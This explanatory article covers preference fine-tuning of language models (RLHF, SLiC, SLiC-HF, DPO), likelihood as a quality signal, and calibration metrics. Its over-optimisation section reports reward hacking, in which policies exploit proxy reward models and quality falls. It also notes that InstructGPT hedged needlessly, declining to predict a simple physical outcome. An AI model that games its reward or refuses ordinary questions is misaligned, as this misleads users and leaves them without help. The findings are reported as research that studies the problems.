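# Human-feedback fine-tuning (RLHF, SLiC-HF and DPO), its cost, and whether a model's own signals can replace it

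## What it means for a model's scores to track quality

A large language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations and choosing among them. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text to teach it which words tend to follow others, then fine-tune it for a task, usually on example answers written by people. Many then add preference training, in which people compare pairs of the model's outputs and training moves the model toward the ones they chose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate scoring model to these comparisons and trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback (SLiC-HF) pushes the probability of the preferred output above that of the other by a set margin. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains on the pairs themselves, without a separate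 scoring model.

Researchers have credited these methods with improving a model's text and with making its probabilities track quality, so that a good answer gets a higher score than a bad one. If the scores do track quality, a system could use them to pick the best of several drafts or to withhold an answer that scores low. Before preference training, a model's scores are a poor guide to quality.

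### How a model scores a text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole output y with n tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which becomes a sum once one takes logarithms:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

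This quantity is the sequence likelihood. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute it for any text, including text the model did not write.

Each factor is below 1, so each added token lowers the product. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.8, a five-token answer has a probability of about 0.33 and a twenty-token answer about 0.01. The usual fix is to divide the log-likelihood by n. This gives the length-normalised likelihood, the average log-probability per token, which is the same for both answers.

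### What supervised fine-tuning teaches

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs. Each training prompt typically has one target output, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the likelihood of that output, token by token.

Research on preference training often uses a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, filtered about three million such posts down to 123,169, keeping those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About 117,000 of these are training examples, each with a post and its author's summary. The team also hired labellers to compare pairs of summaries of the same post, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. The material is rather narrow, with about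 two thirds of the posts concerning relationships. The judgements are also noisy. Two labellers shown the same pair agreed 72% of the time, so no score can match every label.

A model can learn to summarize fairly well by imitating human-written summaries. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model on the TL;DR summaries, and its win rate against the human-written references was 45%. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's output to another's or to a reference text. The judge here was a second model trained on the human comparisons. By this measure, the fine-tuned model's summaries were almost as good as the ones it had learned from. The same paper points out that the quality of the references limits what imitation can achieve.

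SFT doesn't compare outputs with each other. It raises the probability of the target and lowers the probability of everything else, without distinguishing a fine paraphrase from nonsense. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal case in which the training data has many different targets for each prompt, so the model can learn from their relative frequencies how probable each should be. With only one target per prompt, the order of all the other candidates depends on how the model happens to generalise. To address this, the paper introduces SLiC, which adds a training stage that compares candidates.

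Even a model trained ideally, on many target texts for each input, would score texts by how frequent they are rather than how good they are. Stiennon and colleagues list several reasons why a model's probabilities can differ from quality. The training objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also rewards the model for placing probability on every human example, including careless ones. Finally, the model always continues human-written text in training but continues its own text in use, where its probability estimates are less reliable.

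### Probability split among paraphrases

Length distorts these scores, and so does wording, because a model assigns probabilities to strings of characters while people judge meanings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option listed is "whirlpool bath". But "bathtub", which isn't listed, is also a valid answer and a much more common string, so it takes probability that "whirlpool bath" might have had, and "puddle" can score higher. Similarly, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" when the right option reads "U.S. of A."

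This does little harm when the model writes an answer, since any of the valid strings will do, but it matters when someone uses likelihood to rank particular texts. Holtzman and colleagues correct for it by dividing an option's probability given the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:", which measures how much the question raised the option's probability. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61% to 67% on CommonsenseQA, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on ARC-Easy, another science set.

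There is also a limit to how much damage the splitting can do. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the competition as the probability of all the synonyms of each option minus the probability of the option as worded, summed over the options. If the total probability of all unlisted strings is less than the gap between the top two options, reassigning that probability to the options cannot change which one wins. For example, if the leading option is ahead by 15 percentage points and unlisted strings hold 10, the wording did not decide the winner. Open-ended answers have no such guarantee, because there is no short list of options and a long answer can be paraphrased in an enormous number of ways.

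### What better search revealed

The clearest early sign that likelihood might not track quality came from machine translation. Translation systems look for a likely translation using beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the k most probable partial ones at each step. A wider beam (a larger k) considers more candidates and generally finds likelier translations. If likelihood tracked quality, widening the beam would make translations better, or at worst leave them the same.

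Translations got worse when the beam was widened too far. Koehn and Knowles, in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), varied the beam for eight language pairs and found that quality peaked at a width between 4 (Czech to English) and about 30 (English to Romanian), then declined in almost every case, mainly because the translations grew shorter. Normalising scores by length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 for most pairs, but quality still dropped beyond that. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the problem the name "beam search curse". Ott and colleagues, in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), found another cause. Wider beams produced more outputs that merely copied the source sentence, rising from 2.6% of English-to-French outputs at width 1 to 3.5% at width 20, because once a copy has begun, each further copied token is highly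 probable.

Beam search cannot establish which output is most likely, because it discards most candidates along the way. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search that can. A partial translation's score can only fall as tokens are added, so the search can drop any branch that already scores below the best complete translation found. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. For 51.8% of them, the model's most likely output was the empty string. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference translation, while beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3. Beam search missed the most likely output for 57.7% of the sentences, and it was usable because of those misses. In the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Stahlberg likened relying on these search errors to "fighting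 fire with fire".

Length normalisation fixed the lengths, but exact search with it still scored slightly lower than an ordinary beam search without it (36.4 against 37.0) on the part of the test set where Stahlberg and Byrne could compare them. These models give good translations high scores, but not reliably the highest. In an example from *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), the model's ten most likely outputs for a sentence began with the empty one, and the best translation came tenth.

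These models were small by present standards, but Zhao and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in summarisation models of up to two billion parameters, whose output also got worse once the search considered too many candidates. Stiennon and colleagues tested the ordering directly by comparing likelihood with human choices. A natural measure is ranking accuracy, the share of human-labelled pairs in which the model gives the preferred output the higher likelihood. On pairs of TL;DR summaries sampled from a fine-tuned model, the likelihoods of two SFT models agreed with labellers between 54% and 62% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, and labellers agreed with one another about 70% of the time. The longer summary had the higher likelihood in only 26% to 29% of pairs, though labellers chose the longer one slightly more often than not. Using a larger model did not reliably help. *Preference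 Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) later applied ranking accuracy to preference-trained models.

### Ranking, frequency and stated confidence

Researchers use the word "calibration" for several properties, and a model can have one without the others.

A model's scores track quality when better outputs get higher scores. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) calls a model or score with this property quality-calibrated. Only the order of the scores matters for this property, so they need not be probabilities.

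The older and stricter sense, probability calibration, concerns the numbers. Of all the answers a model holds with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The usual yardstick is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

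A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". Most users see only these words. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress that stated confidence is a separate signal from the probabilities inside the model, and that either can be well calibrated while the other is not. They also reviewed the technical reports for recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of the reports.

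To measure how well scores rank good answers above bad ones, Ren and colleagues use Calibration-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. Uninformative scores give 50%. Suppose three good answers have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three bad answers have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The good answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three bad ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The good answer therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine possible good-bad pairs, so Calibration-AUC is 78%.

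A practical use of such scores is selective generation, in which a system withholds its lowest-scoring answers and replies "I don't know" instead. The selective generation curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share withheld. For the six answers it runs as follows:

| Answers withheld | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rest | 50% | 60% | 75% | 67% | 50% | 100% |

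Withholding the two lowest-scoring answers raises accuracy from 50% to 75%. Withholding more lowers accuracy for a while, because the next answers removed are good ones and the bad answer scored 0.7 remains. The area under this curve, Selective-AUC, depends on the model's initial accuracy as well as the order of its scores, so it is a poor basis for comparing different models.

The same six answers show that scores can rank answers well without matching how often they are good, and the reverse. With two bins, split at 0.5, their ECE is 5 percentage points, which is quite good. Halving every score leaves Calibration-AUC at 78% but raises ECE to 24 points. Giving every answer a score of 0.5 brings ECE to zero, but the scores then can't separate good answers from bad. Ren and colleagues prefer Calibration-AUC partly because rescaling the scores can't improve it, and partly because it works for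 scores that are not probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful in deployment, because it leaves the numbers without a meaning. Order is enough for choosing among drafts, but a person deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know how often answers scored 70% are good.

Calibration-AUC is also a harder test than ranking accuracy because it pools answers to different prompts, rather than comparing two answers to the same prompt. Across prompts, an answer's likelihood also depends on how predictable the topic is and how long a reply the question needs.

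Raw likelihood does badly on this harder test. Ren and colleagues sampled four answers per question from PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, and kept the one with the highest score. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around popular misconceptions, sequence likelihood had a Calibration-AUC of 40%, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Length normalisation raised this to 50%, which is chance. For a GPT-3 model the two figures were 41% and 42%, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Misconceptions may also score highly because people often write them. On TL;DR summaries, PaLM-2 reached 50%, and 53% with normalisation. These last figures deserve some caution because the quality labels came from a model that matched human choices only 71% of the time, and such noise pulls any result toward 50%.

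### The claim about human feedback

In their introduction, Ren and colleagues describe preference training as the existing way to address this problem. They write that developers can use human feedback, through RLHF, SLiC-HF or DPO, to bring a model closer to human-judged quality, "resulting in better *quality-calibrated* models". They say human feedback data is expensive to obtain, so they study a cheaper method in which the model evaluates its own answers.

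They support the statement by citing one paper for each method, but they did not test it, since none of their experiments compares a model before and after preference training. At least the RLHF and SLiC-HF papers they cite measured success mainly by win rate, which measures the quality of the texts a model writes. A model can write good summaries and still rank summaries badly. If most of its probability is on good summaries, most of its samples will be good, but it may still assign the higher likelihood to the worse of two particular summaries.

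## How RLHF turns human comparisons into training

In RLHF, the language model learns from human comparisons only through a separate reward model, which scores its outputs. Training rewards the language model for writing outputs that score highly. It does not directly teach the model to assign a higher likelihood to better texts than to worse ones, so any link between likelihood and quality is a by-product.

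Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language models. Most later work follows the recipe from two further OpenAI projects, the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues and InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows written instructions.

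### Collecting comparisons

The process usually starts from an SFT model. Developers sample several outputs for each prompt and ask raters which of two is better. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of the prompt x, the preferred output y_w (for "winner") and the other output y_l (for "loser"). Stiennon and colleagues took their summaries from the SFT model, the current policy (the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing outputs), various baselines and the Reddit users who had summarized their own posts.

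Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that qualities such as tone and politeness are hard to teach through a single "correct" response. To get more comparisons from each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine outputs. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled them all into one dataset. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

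The standard a reward model learns depends on what raters are told to value. For the InstructGPT training data, raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the reward model learned a somewhat different standard from the one used to evaluate the final models.

### Fitting the reward model

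To turn choices into scores, RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden reward and that the chance of a rater choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, y) is the reward of output y for prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When two outputs have equal rewards, raters choose each half the time. When one output's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and when it is higher by 2, they choose it 88% of the time.

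The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new last layer, which produces a single number instead of token probabilities. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss:

loss(θ) = −E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

E is the average over the preference pairs in the dataset, and r_θ is the network's estimate of the reward. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the network scores the preferred output 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred output 1 lower.

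Only differences in reward affect this loss, as Liu and colleagues point out. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a single prompt would leave the loss unchanged. Both OpenAI teams shifted the scores so that human-written outputs averaged zero, but one shift for the whole dataset cannot correct for offsets that differ between prompts. The comparisons therefore give no direct evidence on whether an answer scored 3 on one prompt is better than one scored 2 on another.

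Reward models are fairly good at predicting which of two responses to the same prompt people will prefer. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from four fifths of their raters and tested them on the rest. The models predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, against 72.4% for the raters they had trained on, and raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people chose it 84% of the time. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time, while people chose it 76% of the time. The model overvalued length, which matters when a policy is trained against it.

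### Optimising the policy with PPO

The last stage needs prompts but no raters. It trains the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs y for prompts x. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

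In practice, developers subtract the penalty from the reward of each output:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

If an output is 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the penalty lowers its reward by 6.9β. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, so the reduction is only 0.14. Stiennon and colleagues include the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

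Both teams did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A value network estimates how much reward to expect. PPO then makes tokens more likely if they led to more reward than the estimate, and less likely if they led to less. To keep the updates stable, it removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one round, which was 20% for InstructGPT.

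PPO therefore needs four networks in memory:

| Network | Job | Does training change it? | Parameters for the largest InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the outputs | Yes | 175 billion |
| Value network | Estimates the reward to expect | Yes | 6 billion |
| Reward model | Scores finished outputs | No | 6 billion |
| Reference model | Supplies likelihoods for the KL penalty | No | 175 billion |

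In the summarization work, the policy, value network and reward model were all the same size. With a reference model of that size, there are four networks of 6.7 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The policy and value network need several times more memory because training stores extra values for each of their parameters. Stiennon and colleagues could have saved memory by having these two networks share parameters, but they kept them separate so that updates to the value network couldn't damage the policy early in training.

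Sampling makes the process slow. In SFT the whole target text is known in advance, so the network can process all its tokens in parallel. To write a new text, the network has to run once for every token, because each token depends on the ones before it. InstructGPT's outputs could be up to 1,000 tokens long. PPO also needs fresh outputs after every round, because the old ones came from a policy that has changed. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 outputs in batches of 512, or 500 rounds of writing, scoring and updating. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports a total of one million summaries for its models.

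Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter summarization model with PPO took about 320 GPU-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, this stage took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations per second running for one day), about twelve times as much as SFT. That was under 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3.

### The founding experiments

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on the TL;DR posts, and asked labellers to compare their summaries with those the Reddit authors had written. Labellers preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The larger RLHF model did better still, and its win rate was about 65% after correcting for length, since part of its lead came from writing longer summaries. It also summarized news articles almost as well as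 a model of the same size that had trained on them, although it had no training on news itself.

The RLHF models benefited from thousands of hours of labellers' work, while the SFT models had only summaries written by Reddit users. The team could not afford to have labellers write an equivalent set of high-quality summaries for SFT, so the experiment does not show that comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing them. Outside OpenAI, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the results with the open Pythia models and again found that quality rose with model size.

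InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything a user might type. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used three sets of prompts, written by contractors or submitted by OpenAI's customers. About 13,000 prompts had demonstrations for SFT, 33,000 had rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 had no human labels and were used for PPO. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

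Those comparisons combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. InstructGPT's win rate against an SFT model trained on the contractors' demonstrations was about 73%, which is a better measure of what the later stages added. Training also lowered scores on several standard language tests. Raising β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, did not restore them, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates recovered most of the loss.

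InstructGPT also seems to have learned from its raters to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many factors to predict the outcome. Its developers suspect this happened because they told raters to reward humility, and the reward model learned to reward it too.

### RLHF in current post-training

Developers now use RLHF as one part of post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it in a wider family of preference methods that includes DPO, and describes it as a bridge to the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) finds that RLHF remains the dominant method for making models helpful and safe.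 For mathematics and code, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the two kinds of training can share an objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and differ only in where the reward comes from. The results below therefore apply to any reward that developers maximise under this penalty.

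### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)])

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. Since r(x, y) equals β log exp(r(x, y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The inner denominator is the reference probability, scaled up for outputs with a high reward. These scaled values do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Let Z(x) be their sum over all outputs. Dividing by it gives a proper policy, π*:

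π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. The best policy is the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to add up to 1.

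*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, proves the result this way, and *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives it using calculus. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief about what to write, the reward as evidence, and the best policy as the updated belief.

### What this implies for ranking

Taking logarithms shows what the likelihoods of this ideal policy measure:

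log π*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Only the middle term involves the reward. The first is the model's likelihood from before preference training, including its faults, and the last depends on the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the better one a probability of 0.2 and the worse one 0.8, and their rewards are 1 and 0, so raters would choose the better answer 73% of the time. With β = 1, the better answer's weight is 0.2 × e, or 0.54, and the worse answer's weight stays at 0.8. Dividing by their sum, 1.34, gives the better answer a probability of 0.40. Training has doubled its probability, but it still ranks second. With β = 0.5, its weight is 0.2 × e², or 1.48, and its probability is 0.65, so it ranks first.

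In general, the better of two answers y₁ and y₂ has the higher likelihood only if

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) > β · log[π_ref(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)]

In the example, this holds when β is below 0.72. A longer summary needs a considerably larger reward lead to rank first. If the reference model gives every token a probability of 0.8, a 48-token summary has a log-likelihood 5.4 lower than a 24-token one. With β = 1, the longer summary needs a reward lead of 5.4, so more than 99% of raters would have to prefer it. With β = 0.02, a lead of 0.11 is enough.

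Some evidence suggests that the SFT model's likelihood adds little useful information by this stage. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on pairs of summaries from their RLHF models, the likelihoods of their SFT models matched labellers' preferences no more than 50% of the time, while their reward models matched them 62% of the time.

Comparing answers to different prompts is harder still. For a second prompt, the reference model might again give two answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, but with rewards of −4 and −5. The reward gap is the same, so with β = 0.5 the trained probabilities are again 0.65 and 0.35. An answer with a reward of −4 now has a likelihood of 0.65, while the worse answer to the first prompt, with a reward of 0, has only 0.35. This happens because Z(x) normalizes the probabilities separately for each prompt, which removes the difference in reward level between prompts.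 It would lower the model's score on a measure such as Calibration-AUC, which pools answers to many prompts.

Subtracting the reference log-likelihood removes one of the two problems. Rearranging the formula gives

β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

This ratio ranks the answers to one prompt exactly by reward, and DPO builds on it, but the prompt-specific constant remains.

These results describe the ideal policy, which PPO only approximates. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, if one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the ideal policy would multiply the odds in its favour by e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹. A few hundred rounds of training are unlikely to produce so large a change. The formula also would not fit InstructGPT exactly, because its objective included pretraining text. PPO learns from outputs that the policy generates, so it does little directly to change how the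 policy ranks texts it rarely produces. The theory gives no reason to expect likelihood to match the reward's ranking in full, but how closely a trained model matches it has to be measured.

### Reward over-optimisation

A smaller β makes likelihood follow the reward more closely, which helps only if the reward matches human judgement. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and a policy trained against it tends to find outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

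Stiennon and colleagues saw this in an early version of their system. They trained policies with different values of β and had labellers judge the summaries. Moderate optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model still gave them high scores. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

Measuring the effect in detail would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

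They did this both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, and simple curves fitted it well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, they are:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

PPO: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

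For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and the entire gain is lost at twice that distance. The curve, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus simple random noise, it would overstate each gain, but the gold reward would keep rising.

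Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold reward, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. At a given distance from the starting policy, runs with a KL penalty had no higher gold reward than runs without one, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The team warns that this may depend on the training settings. They add that a gold reward model cannot reveal errors in the human labels themselves, such as raters choosing answers that only look right.

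The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 judging the outputs. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO also fit these results well.

More recent work asks how far a given amount of data lets a policy move safely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the possible gain in true reward. It grows roughly as

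√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the reference model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. The return on data is also slow. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by only about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 57% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model, and have not yet tested the formula with human raters or with policies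 trained by reinforcement learning.

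## Training on sequence likelihood directly: SLiC and SLiC-HF

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) ranks several outputs for the same prompt by quality, then trains the model directly to give the better ones higher likelihood. In RLHF, by contrast, likelihoods change only as a side effect of raising reward. The original 2022 version of SLiC needed no human judgements because it ranked outputs by their similarity to a reference text. SLiC-HF, published the following year, ranks them by human preference.

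### Ranking candidates by similarity

SLiC adds a third stage after pretraining and fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues (2022) used beam search to generate candidate outputs, usually 15, from a fine-tuned model for each prompt in its training data. Each prompt already had a target text, so a candidate's similarity to that text could serve as a measure of its quality.

They computed similarity from the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the network produces for each token before predicting the next one. These vectors reflect context, so a paraphrase can score well without repeating the target's words. For every span of n tokens in the candidate, the method finds the most similar span in the target and averages these best matches to get a precision, Pₙ. Matching the target's spans against the candidate in the same way gives a recall, Rₙ. Precision falls when the candidate contains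 material that the target lacks, and recall falls when it leaves something out. The two combine as

Fₙ = 2PₙRₙ / (Pₙ + Rₙ)

and the similarity score s is the sum of Fₙ for spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens.

This score needs no second model and adds little computation. It also differs from ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference text, which the team used for evaluation. This matters because training directly on ROUGE can raise the ROUGE score without improving the text.

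### The losses

The simplest way to train on this ranking is the rank loss. It takes two candidates for a prompt x, where y₊ is more similar to the target than y₋:

rank loss = max(0, δ − log p(y₊ | x) + log p(y₋ | x))

The loss is zero once the log-likelihood of y₊ exceeds that of y₋ by at least the margin δ. The team set δ to 10 for its final models, so y₊ must be at least about 22,000 times as likely as y₋ for the loss to reach zero.

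The team also tried three alternatives. The margin loss multiplies δ by the difference in similarity, so a much better candidate needs a larger lead. The list-wise loss sorts all the candidates and multiplies δ by the number of places between each two, so the best must lead the second by δ and the fourth by 3δ. The expected-reward loss has no margin. It raises the average similarity of the candidates, weighting each by its share of their total probability:

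expected-reward loss = −Σᵢ s(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ | x) / Σⱼ p(yⱼ | x)

All four losses involve only the sampled candidates, so on their own they could pull the model away from what it learned in fine-tuning. SLiC therefore adds a regulariser with weight λ. This is either cross-entropy (the ordinary SFT loss on the target text) or the KL divergence, at each target token, between the next-token probabilities of the model in training and the fine-tuned model.

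### Results without human labels

Zhao and colleagues tested these choices on a 500-million-parameter model and four summarization datasets. The rank loss raised average ROUGE by 4.3% over fine-tuning alone, and the other three losses raised it by about 3.5%. The order of the candidates therefore seems to matter more than the size of the differences between them. In separate experiments, ranking by hidden states worked about as well as ranking by ROUGE (gains of 3.2% and 3.3%), while ranking by token vectors that ignore context gave only 1.6%. Adding either regulariser raised the gain from 3.5% to about 4.1%. The largest gain, 4.9%, came from starting with the fine-tuned checkpoint that best predicted held-out text, rather than the one with the highest ROUGE.

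SLiC also largely removed the loss of quality with wide beam searches. On a set of Reddit stories, the fine-tuned model's score on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, fell from 27.8 with a beam width of 1 to 24.1 with a width of 20. After SLiC, it was 30.0 at both widths. On the other three datasets, the score rose with beam width and then levelled off.

SLiC also made length normalisation unnecessary. Removing it lowered the fine-tuned model's average ROUGE by 5.2% but barely changed the SLiC model's. The SLiC model didn't need repetition blocking either, a rule that stops a model from writing the same phrase again. On the Reddit stories, immediate repetitions appeared in 0.9% of the fine-tuned model's summaries, 0.03% of the SLiC model's and 0.09% of the human-written references.

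These results are fairly good evidence that likelihood had become a better guide to quality among candidates for the same prompt. But "quality" here means closeness to a single reference, which may be poor. The team also searched no more than 20 candidates at a time, so the most likely output overall could still be bad.

The gains held for models from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. On news articles, a 200-million-parameter model trained with SLiC scored higher than a 2-billion-parameter model that was only fine-tuned.

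### Learning the order from people

SLiC-HF keeps the rank loss but applies it to human preferences. In the notation used for RLHF, with y_w as the preferred output and y_l as the other, the loss is

loss = max(0, δ − log p(y_w | x) + log p(y_l | x)) − λ log p(y_ref | x)

The last term is the cross-entropy regulariser, where y_ref is either the human-written reference or the best-ranked candidate. Zhao and colleagues (2023) chose cross-entropy partly because it does not require a second copy of the model, as a KL penalty does.

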